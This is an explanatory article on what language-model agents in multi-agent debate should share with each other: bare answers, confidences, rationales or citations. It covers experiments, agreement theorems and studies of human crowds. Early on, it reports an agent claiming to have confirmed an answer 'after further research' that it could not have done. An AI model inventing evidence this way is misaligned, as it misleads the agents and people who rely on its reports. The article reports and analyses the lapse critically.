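# What interacting language agents should share with each other to correct errors

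## What can agents tell each other, and how is error correction measured?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read each other's responses and revise their own. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. It picks its words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use those differences by letting the copies read each other's work.

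An agent can share its conclusion, its confidence, its reasons, or a source the others can consult. The choice matters because any of these can spread a mistake as easily as a correction.

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) asked two copies of ChatGPT in what country the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born. One copy answered Spain, and the other correctly answered Cuba. Suppose the second agent now writes to the first. The wording below is illustrative.

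| Message format | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Cuba. |
| Confidence | Cuba. I put the chance that this is right at 80%. |
| Rationale | Cuba. Spain looks like a guess from the surname, which is just as common in Latin America, and the short biographies I remember mention Cuba. |
| Evidence citation | Cuba. The opening line of his encyclopedia entry gives the birthplace; here are the link and the sentence. |

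A bare answer is a conclusion with no reason, source or degree of certainty. A confidence is the probability that one's own answer is right. The agent may state it, or an experimenter may measure it, for instance by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives that answer. A confidence is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. A rationale is the written reasoning an agent gives for its answer. An evidence citation points to a source, quotation, observation or tool result that the receiver can check for itself.

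That last condition is easy to miss. In the real exchange, the agent that had answered Spain switched to Cuba and wrote that it could confirm this "after further research", though it had no means of doing research. Its statement sounds like a citation but names no source that the reader could open.

Experiments rarely isolate one format. In Du and colleagues' experiments, agents received each other's reasoning together with the final answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had every agent give a rationale, a final answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then trimmed the rationales to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and showed each agent its peers' responses, most confident first. So when a paper reports that "debate" helped or hurt, the result applies to the whole combination, and the parts have to be tested separately to learn which one was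 responsible. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?* by preparing four versions of the same incoming message: the full text, the final-answer line alone, the text without that line, and no peer message at all. Even this probably doesn't fully separate the reasoning from the answer, since an argument without its last line will often give the answer away.

### The debate procedure

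The standard procedure comes from Du and colleagues, who first posted it in 2023.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it without seeing the others.
2. A program copies the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt, with an instruction to use them as additional information and give an updated answer.
3. All agents revise at the same time. The program repeats the exchange for as many rounds as the experimenter has chosen.
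4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer counts as the group's answer.

In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one agent got this right and the other arrived at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct working, the mistaken agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and gave 560. In the third round, it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and gave 595. That message contains no new calculation, so the transcript doesn't show whether the agent checked the working or just accepted the other agent's answer.

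The wording of a prompt affects how readily agents defer to each other. Du and colleagues compared telling agents to base their answers on other agents' opinions with telling them to treat those opinions as additional advice. After three rounds of debate on grade-school mathematics, agents reached 96.1% consensus with the first wording and 92.3% with the second. The debates that converged more slowly reached better answers.

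Researchers also count rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the separate first answers as round one, so their usual set-up of three agents and two rounds contains one exchange and six responses in all. Batra and colleagues call the first answers round zero.

### Why accuracy after debate proves little by itself

In early experiments by Du and colleagues, a single agent answered 67% of 100 arithmetic problems correctly, while debate reached 81.8%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77% and 85%. But debate also uses more agents and gives each one a second attempt, so we can't tell from a comparison with one agent answering once how much of the gain came from communication, meaning the agents reading each other's answers.

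To control for the number of agents, an experimenter can compare debate with a majority vote, which picks the most common of the answers the agents gave before any exchange. Du and colleagues ran this comparison with six agents voting, to match the computation used in their debates. The vote scored 75% on arithmetic and 81% on the word problems, and debate scored higher on both. The gap on the word problems was four questions, which could by itself be due to chance, but debate also scored higher on two other sets of word problems.

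*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote among five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. Most of the vote's lead comes from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. Without arithmetic, both average a little over 73%. In either case, exchanging messages added little or nothing to the gain from voting.

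The vote does not account for the benefit of a second attempt, so experimenters use a reflection control, in which the agents revise for the same number of rounds without seeing each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave 1,017 word problems with awkwardly large numbers to groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One agent answering once got 25.6% right. The debating groups got 58.8%, but groups that revised without peers got 61.0%, so the gain over a single answer can't be credited to discussion. Groups that read reasoning about unrelated problems got 63.2%. Another attempt may have helped so much because the first prompt had asked for at most four lines of working.

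Reflection, or private revision, does not always beat debate. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) compared the two in 12 multiple-choice settings in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than debate when tied votes counted as wrong. Much of that gap came from the ties. When they instead gave each tie partial credit equal to its chance of being broken correctly, private revision scored between 1.6 points below debate and 0.4 points above it.

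Debate has to be compared with both revising alone and voting, because the result of one comparison doesn't establish the result of the other. Revising alone made one of the three models that Batra and colleagues tested less accurate, so debate beat revising alone for that model without clearly beating the vote. They also found that scoring a failure to state a readable answer as an error inflated debate's advantage over the vote from roughly one percentage point to about three. Agents failed this way most often in their first response, so the scoring counted against the vote.

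### Corrections and corruptions

Even a fair comparison of accuracies shows only the difference between corrections and corruptions. A correction is a change from a wrong answer to a right one after the agents read each other's messages, and a corruption is the reverse. Suppose a group answers 100 questions and its first majority is right on 60.

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
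|---|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 50 | 10 (corruptions) | 60 |
| Wrong before debate | 12 (corrections) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by 2 points, from 60% to 62%, because the agents make 12 corrections and 10 corruptions. A group that made 2 corrections and no corruptions would show the same gain, but the two groups need different fixes. The agents in the table receive plenty of useful information but can't reliably tell it from harmful information. If they kept all the corrections and avoided all the corruptions, they would reach 72%. The agents in the other group hardly respond to the messages they receive.

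Real debates show the same pattern. When Li and colleagues had three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debate 200 questions, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. The debate turned 6 of 152 correct majority answers wrong and 5 of 48 wrong ones right. The balance was much worse in a test that *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where ordinary debate turned 14.85% of answers from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right. Offering agents a reward for being right may not help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) included such a reward in the prompt and found no significant drop in changes from right to wrong.

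Corrections should be counted along with corruptions. Li and colleagues calculated that, across 6,525 debates among openly available models, keeping every first majority answer would have prevented 251 corruptions but also lost 804 corrections.

Rates can mislead as well as totals. Bertalanič and Fortuna report a vulnerability rate, the share of right answers that agents abandon, and a recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that they repair. Applied to the group in the table, these are 10/60, or 17%, and 12/40, or 30%. Recovery looks comfortably ahead. Now give the same group easier questions, so that it starts with 90 right, and hold both rates fixed. It makes 3 corrections and 15 corruptions, and accuracy falls to 78%. In general, with starting accuracy *p*, recovery rate *r* and vulnerability rate *v*, debate helps only if

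$$r(1-p) > vp$$

For this group the break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 64%. The rates would probably vary with the questions, since Du and colleagues found it very difficult to talk an agent out of a fact that all the copies had agreed on from the start. Still, a debate format may lower accuracy on easy questions even if it raises accuracy on hard ones.

It also has to be clear whether a measure counts groups or individual agents. The table tracks each group's majority answer, while vulnerability and recovery track individual agents. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, the Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of their right ones, but their groups still did worse than groups whose agents revised alone. Agents also change answers when they revise alone, so the effect of the messages can only be measured as the difference between the two conditions.

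### When agreement is weak evidence

Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all agents end with the same wrong answer. In the example above, 38 final answers were wrong. Accuracy would be 62% whether the agents split two to one on most of those questions or agreed on all of them. But whoever oversees the group can take a split as a sign that the question needs another look. Batra and colleagues found more wrong unanimity after debate than after reflection in all three of their models.

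How much an agreement is worth depends on how often the agents fail together. Score each of three agents 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two of them. The number of effective independent voters, meaning the number of independent voters whose combined judgement would be worth as much as that of the correlated group, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

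*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for a group of any size. If each agent is right with probability *p*, the average of three scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 2ρ)/3, and the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *n* = 3/(1 + 2ρ). For *N* agents, the formula becomes *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ however many agents there are.

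To see how this affects agreement, suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. With probability ρ they all copy one common answer, and otherwise they answer independently.

| ρ | Effective independent voters | How often all three agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 37% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 94% | 71% |

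As agents' errors become more correlated, the agents agree more often, but their agreement becomes less informative. Three independent agents that are each wrong on 30% of questions make the same mistake on only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so their agreement is good evidence that they are right. When their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.9, they agree nearly all the time, and an answer they agree on is only about one percentage point more likely to be right than a single agent's answer.

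The formula describes the spread of the average vote, and predicting accuracy from it requires a further assumption. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes that assumption when it approximates a correlated group by an independent one of the effective size. The copying model, which *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) analyses, shows how inaccurate this approximation can be. At ρ = 0.5, even a very large group has at most two effective voters. Two independent voters who settle ties with a coin would be right 70% of the time, but the large group's majority is right about 85% of the time, because it is almost always right when the agents do not copy. The number of effective voters is therefore better used to measure dependence between agents than to predict the group's accuracy.

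Agents' errors can also be correlated before they exchange any messages. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labeled the same items without communicating. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Earlier work reviewed in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that such correlations were stronger among more capable models.

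Three debating agents should therefore be compared with the same agents under reflection, where each revises alone, and which may already be equivalent to well under three independent voters. Batra and colleagues make this comparison, then repeat it on only the questions where the first answers differed, because a mixture of very easy and very hard questions makes any set of agents look correlated. In both comparisons, the debating agents were closer to a single voter than the agents that revised alone.

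## What information does each kind of message lose?

Agents can lose information in conversation even if they all reason perfectly. To study this, economists and computer scientists use an ideal reasoner called a Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each possible answer (its prior) and adjusts these probabilities exactly as far as new evidence warrants (the result is its posterior). It also knows what the other agents might have seen and how they would react to it. Language models don't work like this, but if an ideal reasoner can't recover something from a message, no real agent can do so reliably, so the theory sets an upper limit on what each message format can achieve.

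### Bare answers can lock in an early mistake

In separate 1992 papers, Banerjee and the team of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how sensible people deciding in sequence can all copy the same error. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the simplest version of the model. Agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another, and the two answers are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private signal, which is evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other agents' signals. Each also sees the earlier answers, but not the signals behind them. An undecided agent follows its own signal.

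The first agent answers as its signal suggests. So does the second, even if its signal contradicts the first answer and leaves the odds even. The first two answers therefore reveal the first two signals. If both answers are yes and the third agent's signal points to no, the three signals together still favour yes by 7 to 3, so the third agent answers yes. It would have answered yes whatever its signal was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from that answer. The fourth agent faces the same choice and also says yes, as does everyone after it, in what is called an information cascade.

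If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. The outcome thus depends on the first pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the sequence locks onto the wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%$$

About 99% of sequences are locked into one answer by the time ten agents have answered, so the thousandth agent is hardly more accurate than the eleventh. If the agents had shared their signals, they could have followed the majority of those signals, which becomes more accurate with every few signals added.

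| What the agents share | How often the result is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 signal | 30% |
| 3 signals | 21.6% |
| 5 signals | 16.3% |
| 7 signals | 12.6% |
| 9 signals | 9.9% |
| Bare answers in sequence, however many agents follow | 15.5% |

A sequence of bare answers is worth only slightly more than five pooled signals, even with a hundred agents. A majority of 101 pooled signals would be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 questions.

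The outcome also depends on what undecided agents do. In the standard model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, undecided agents toss a coin, and the sequence ends up wrong 24.7% of the time, not much better than one agent alone. The coin toss sometimes makes the second agent repeat the first answer against its own signal, and the third agent can't tell when this has happened. A second agent that slightly overrates its own signal would always follow it, which makes every agent from the third on more accurate.

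A better-informed first speaker can do harm. If everyone knows that the first agent's signal is slightly more accurate than the rest, the second agent defers to it at once, and the whole sequence rests on one signal that is wrong nearly 30% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a traditional remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in order from least to most senior.

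An ideal reasoner in a cascade knows that a hundred identical answers may carry no more weight than two signals, so one new public signal against them is enough to make the next agent rely on its own evidence again. Real agents may mistakenly treat each of the hundred answers as independent evidence. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that language agents also form cascades if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

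In the usual debate procedure, all agents give their first answers before they see anyone else's, which avoids the pure form of the problem. In this simple model, an ideal reasoner could infer nine agents' signals from their nine first answers. But real evidence varies in strength, and an agent that is 51% sure sends the same bare answer as one that is 99% sure. From the second round on, the answers also depend on messages the agents have already read.

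### Confidences can agree without pooling the facts

Adding a confidence to an answer conveys how strongly the agent believes it. In theory, exchanging confidences can also bring two agents to agreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior can't hold different posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know them, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two ideal reasoners with the same prior can reach the same probability in finitely many steps by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising after each statement.

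The two parties reach agreement by treating each other's number as evidence about what the other has seen, not by haggling. Econlib (2015) quotes Cowen and Hanson describing an opinion as a powerful summary of everything its holder knows.

A summary can still leave out the one fact that matters. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private and have to judge whether the two coins match. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says the probability of a match is 50%, and she would have said the same if she had seen tails. Bob says 50% for the same reason. They agree from the start, and each knows everything about the other's opinion, but they can repeat 50% forever without learning whether the coins match. If Alice says "heads" instead, Bob can tell.

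Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any small change to the probabilities removes such failures. If both coins come up heads 51% of the time, Alice says 51% after heads and 49% after tails, so Bob can infer her coin from her number. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* gives a similar example with two dice whose faces have probabilities between 16.4% and 17.0%. Each player's estimate of the probability that the dice match then reveals what that player rolled.

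This escape requires very precise answers. If Alice rounds to the nearest 5%, she says 50% after either result and the failure returns. Rounding to whole percentages would hide nearly every face of the dice. Bikhchandani and colleagues found the same effect in cascades where agents answered on a scale from 0 to 1 and were penalised by the squared distance from the truth. With 70% signals and only the options 0, 0.5 and 1, the first agent chooses 0.5 because 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than to 1. Its answer reveals nothing about its signal, so every later agent also chooses 0.5, and the typical error is 0.5. Five options reduce the error to below 0.2. With 51% signals, however, even 49 options are no better than three. The failures may therefore be common among agents that give round numbers, even if they are mathematically rare.

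With enough precision, confidences can carry far more than answers. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show this with a chain of private facts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In one case, Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃, Bob knows *b*₂, and the probability that the right answer is yes is

$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Suppose the facts are +1, −1 and +1. The probability of yes is 45%, so the best answer is no. Alice doesn't know *b*₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her and she says 70%. Bob infers that *b*₁ is +1, adds his own fact and says 55%. Alice infers from this that *b*₂ is −1 and arrives at 45%, which is what she would believe if they had shared all their facts.

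If they exchange only answers, Alice says yes and Bob, at 55%, says yes too. He would also have said yes if *b*₂ were +1, which would have put him at 85%, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and says yes again. Over all combinations of facts, their final answer differs from the best one a quarter of the time.

Alice can decode Bob's 55% only if it is his true posterior. Shi and colleagues analyse two distortions: stating every probability too strongly or too weakly, and leaning towards a number the agent has just heard. If a distortion is regular, a correction learned from past conversations can undo it.

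They also tested four GPT models on small mazes, with half of the map hidden from each agent. For three of the models, stating probabilities for the next move worked no better than naming a move, and for the fourth it worked only slightly better. After a learned correction of this kind, the average success rate at least doubled for every model. But some of that gain had little to do with pooling information. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the learned correction.

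An outsider who reads only the confidences usually can't tell whether a conversation made sense. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two ideal reasoners. In one example, the speakers say 25% four times in a row and then agree on 75%. The exception is that if one speaker says 0% or 100%, the other has to agree immediately, because being certain amounts to claiming a proof.

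### Citations reveal shared evidence

Confidences also leave out where the evidence came from. Suppose a listener starts at 50% and hears from two agents that are both 80% confident in the same answer. If the agents read different articles whose errors are independent, each article multiplies the odds by 4. The odds become 16 to 1, so the listener should be 16/17, or about 94%, confident. If the agents read the same article, the listener should count it only once and be 80% confident.

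The listener hears "80%" twice whether the two agents read the same article or have independent evidence, so no rule for combining the two numbers can be right in both cases, even if the agents are perfectly calibrated. If the listener assumes independence, the error grows as more agents report from the same article, and a third such report would raise the listener's estimate to 98.5%. If the agents name the article, the listener can easily see the overlap.

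A listener who knows that the evidence might overlap, but not whether it does, can do no better than compromise. In another example from *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, someone flips a biased coin twice. The coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and its favoured side comes up 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves to 94%. If they saw the same flip, the pooled evidence supports only 90%, and if they saw different flips, it supports 99%. If Abigail also said "I saw the first flip", Benjamin would know which of these two figures was right.

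Overlap can also arise during the conversation. Suppose Alice has read the article and is 80% confident, while Bob has read nothing and adopts her 80%. If Alice treats Bob's 80% as an independent opinion in the next round, she moves to 94%, although there is no new evidence. An ideal reasoner would remember that Bob's number came from her own, but an agent that looks only at the latest messages might not. Engineers call this "data incest", a term that Jain and Krishnamurthy apply to language agents. Bob could prevent the mistake by citing Alice as his source.

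A citation doesn't always reveal the whole overlap. Two articles may rely on the same press release, so the listener may have to check the articles' own sources. Copies of a language model have a harder problem, because much of what they know comes from the same training text, and they usually can't say which part of it led to an answer. When two copies "remember" that Lozano-Pérez was born in Cuba, they may be relying on the same sentence without being able to cite it.

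Evidence alone also leaves the listener to work out what it means, and sending all of it may take too long. One word is enough in the coin-matching game, but the evidence in a dispute about a large program might be a hundred files.

### Rationales mix evidence with inference

An ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so it would learn from the facts in a rationale but not from the steps that lead from those facts to the conclusion. Real agents miss some of what follows from what they know, so the steps can matter to them as much as the facts.

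In Du and colleagues' gem problem, the mistaken agent could find the error by repeating the calculation in the correct agent's working, without having to trust that agent, even though the working contained no new evidence. A bare answer of 595 with a confidence of 95% would have shown only that another agent strongly disagreed.

The rationale for Cuba is harder to test. The listener can consider whether Spain looks like a guess from the surname. But it can't inspect "the short biographies I remember", so it has to take that evidence on trust. It also can't tell whether two agents remember the same biography, so it could count the same evidence twice, an error that a citation would expose.

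*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) warns that without verification, shared reasoning can turn into persuasive cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that take no resources to send and that nobody can check. Such messages may change what the listener believes without improving its decisions. The paper proposes replacing free-form rationales with a short explanation and a set of structured claims that the listener can audit. This would spare the listener from having to separate the testable parts of a rationale from the rest.

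Even a complete and honest rationale helps only if the listener can use it. When Shi and colleagues gave agents their partner's full response in the maze task, including the reasoning, success fell close to zero for both models they tested, even though one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. In principle, the full responses contained at least as much information as the bare probabilities, so the agents must have failed to extract it.

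### Where real agents depart from the ideal

The agreement theorem assumes a common prior, honest reports and ideal updating. Real agents violate all three assumptions, and the theory suggests what goes wrong when each one fails.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic even for people. Different language models have different training, so one model's 80% confidence may reflect its starting assumptions more than any evidence. Copies of the same model have more similar priors, but their evidence also overlaps the most. *TRACE* (2026) therefore treats applying Aumann's theorem to debates between language models as a modelling assumption.

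An honest agent says 80% only if that is the probability it holds, and it cites only evidence that exists. A listener who believed the claim of "further research" about Cuba would have counted evidence that nobody had. An honest agent also mentions the sources that point the other way, because leaving them out can make even a true citation misleading.

Ideal updating is probably the most demanding of the three. The listener has to infer what the speaker saw to arrive at that number, which is easy with coins and very hard with most real questions. Agents might instead average their opinions, which brings them to agreement without either working out what the other knows. Abigail and Benjamin would then stay at 90%, where they both started, although 94% is the right conclusion from what they said.

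Later work has replaced these assumptions with weaker ones. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes no common prior and requires only conversation calibration. For example, when an agent says 70% just after hearing 60%, the event should happen in 70% of such cases, and the same should hold for every other pair of numbers. A designer can check this against past questions whose answers are known.

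When both parties meet this condition, their predictions differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of questions after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones. Getting within 10 percentage points on 90% of questions takes at most 1,000 rounds. If they instead exchange recommended actions, and measure agreement by how much worse each thinks the other's choice would be, the bound is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same ε and δ. Real agents may agree much sooner, but the theorem guarantees very little about a debate of two or three rounds.

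### When exchanged predictions are enough

Better calibration would not have helped with the two coins, because both players were already perfectly calibrated at 50%. The answer depended on how their pieces of evidence combined.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) distinguishes substitutes from complements. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already has the other. In the extreme case of two copies of the same article, the second adds nothing. Evidence is complementary if having one piece makes the other more useful. The coins are an extreme case, since either one is useless alone. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the evidence consists of substitutes, and remains so whatever the conversation has ruled out, then two ideal reasoners who nearly agree hold beliefs close to those they would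 hold if they pooled all their evidence.

The guarantee is informative only when the two predictions are very close. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between them, their average squared distance from the pooled prediction is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical distance of no more than 10 percentage points, ε has to be one billionth, which means the two predictions typically differ by about 0.006 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound, and many real cases should turn out better. But two agents both saying 80% is not enough to meet this requirement, even if their evidence is of the right kind.

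*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader condition, called weak learning. Whenever someone with both agents' evidence could beat a constant guess, at least one agent must be able to beat it slightly using only its own evidence. If that holds, agents who share only their predictions can match the best predictor in a chosen class that uses all the evidence. Linear predictors, which add up the separate contributions of each piece of evidence, satisfy the condition. So two ideal reasoners who agree do at least as well as the best linear predictor, whatever their prior. This guarantee doesn't help with the coins, because the best linear prediction from two fair coins is also 50%.

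Sharing confidences is thus most promising when each agent has separate evidence for or against an answer, such as different symptoms of the same disease. It is least promising when the answer depends on a combination of facts, as when one agent knows which drug a patient takes and another knows which drug is dangerous to combine with it. Neither fact may be alarming by itself, so the agents have to state the facts and not only their confidences.

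Stating the relevant fact can also be much shorter than talking until everyone agrees. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which ten well-chosen bits would be enough for the best decision, but agents agree on an action immediately and earn at most 1/32 out of a maximum of 1. Continuing until the agreement can no longer change may not be practical either, because the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the number of things an agent might have seen. Doubling that number would then double the length of the conversation, while an agent that reported what it saw would need only one more bit.

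Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that a short, useful message exists whenever the weak learning condition holds, and in some cases where it fails. Their algorithm can find a nearly optimal message in reasonable time, though that message may be exponentially longer than the shortest possible one. The algorithm needs a complete list of what each agent might see, how likely each combination is, and how good each decision would be, information that the designer of a multi-agent debate rarely has.

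## Do people get more accurate when they see each other's answers?

People don't update their beliefs as exactly as ideal reasoners do, so we need experiments to find out how exchanging bare answers affects them. In most of these experiments, each participant estimates a quantity, such as the number of sweets in a jar, sees other people's estimates and then revises. The research grew out of the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. Averaging works because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so many researchers worried that people who saw each other's estimates would all start to err in the same direction.

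### How a crowd's error relates to its members' errors

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 80, 100 and 150. They see their mean, 110, and each moves halfway towards it.

| | Estimates | Mean | Members' average squared error | Variance of the estimates | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80, 100, 150 | 110 | 967 | 867 | 100 |
| After | 95, 105, 130 | 110 | 317 | 217 | 100 |

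In both rows, the crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance. This holds for any *n* estimates *x*ᵢ with mean x̄ and truth *T*:

$$(\bar{x}-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring and averaging these errors gives the variance of the estimates plus the crowd's squared error. The cross term drops out because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

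A crowd can lose diversity without becoming less accurate, because its members' average squared error can fall by as much as the variance does. In the example, both fall by 650, so the crowd's error doesn't change. The members become more accurate on average, although the one who was exactly right is now off by 5. The exchange doesn't help someone who only wants the mean.

Moving toward the mean may even mislead someone who looks at the range of estimates. If the three people move halfway to the mean once more, their estimates become 102.5, 107.5 and 120. These are closer to the truth on average than before, but all of them are too high, so an observer who expects the truth to lie within their range will be wrong.

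### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's mean, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

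A few enormous estimates pulled up the average. The first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms, which amounts to using the geometric mean as the crowd's answer. The geometric mean for this question was 132.

Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the variance without significantly reducing the crowd's error. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's estimates. With the 12 estimates sorted, an observer starting from the middle had to go about one estimate further out on each side to enclose the truth than in groups that saw no one else's estimates. Participants nevertheless became more confident than those who revised alone. Lorenz and colleagues call this a psychological trap, which seems only half right, because participants had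 some reason to feel surer of their estimates. The average individual squared error equals the crowd's squared error plus the variance, so when the variance fell and the crowd's error did not rise, the individual estimates must have improved on average. The trap is more dangerous for an outsider, who may mistake 12 similar and confident estimates for 12 independent confirmations.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found more favourable results with larger groups. Each of their 13 trials had two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, everyone was linked to four others. In the centralised network, one randomly chosen person was linked to everyone else, and the others were linked only to that person. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph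 who were wearing hats. They then revised twice, each time after seeing the average estimate of the people they were linked to, which for 39 people in the centralised network was one person's estimate. Eight more groups of 40 revised without seeing anyone else's estimates, as a human version of the reflection control.

| Condition | Error of the group's mean before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
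| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person pulls the mean towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person pulls the mean away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No communication | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the first estimates. In the decentralised networks, the spread of the estimates shrank by 43%, yet the error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 trials. The spread shrank just as much in the centralised networks, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve or worsen overall, because the result depended on the central person.

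Individual error fell by 23% in the decentralised networks but by only 3% among people who revised alone, so nearly all of the improvement in the networks came from seeing other people's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna's language agents, by contrast, gained slightly more from revising alone than from debate.

Exchanging answers generally seems to make individuals more accurate. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024), which combines data from several experiments, found that people were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, whether they exchanged numbers or talked. In decentralised networks, they tended to improve even when the group's average got worse. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that language models estimating the number of discs in a jar also improved somewhat after seeing each other's numbers.

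### Why the group's mean moves

Becker and colleagues explain their results with a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot studied in 1974. Each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their own old estimate and the average they see. If everyone has the same number of links and gives their own estimate the same weight, the mean should stay the same, as in the example with three people. It moves if some people give their own estimate more weight than others do.

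| Who moves halfway to 110 | New estimates | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 95, 105, 130 | 110 |
| All except the person who said 100 | 95, 100, 130 | 108.3 |
| All except the person who said 150 | 95, 105, 150 | 116.7 |

A group becomes more accurate when its more accurate members revise their answers less. This is roughly what happened in the experiment, where people with larger errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41). Part of the reason is that bad estimates tend to be further from everyone else's, so they have further to move. But a correlation of 0.25 remained after Becker and colleagues adjusted for that distance. The groups in which this tendency was strongest also improved the most. The people who knew more probably felt surer of their estimates, even though nobody told the others how sure they were.

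In a centralised network, the central person's estimate matters more than anyone's stubbornness. Suppose one of the three people is at the centre, the other two see only that person's estimate, and everyone again moves halfway towards what they see.

| Estimate of the central person | New mean |
|---|---|
| 80 | 102.5 |
| 100 | 107.5 |
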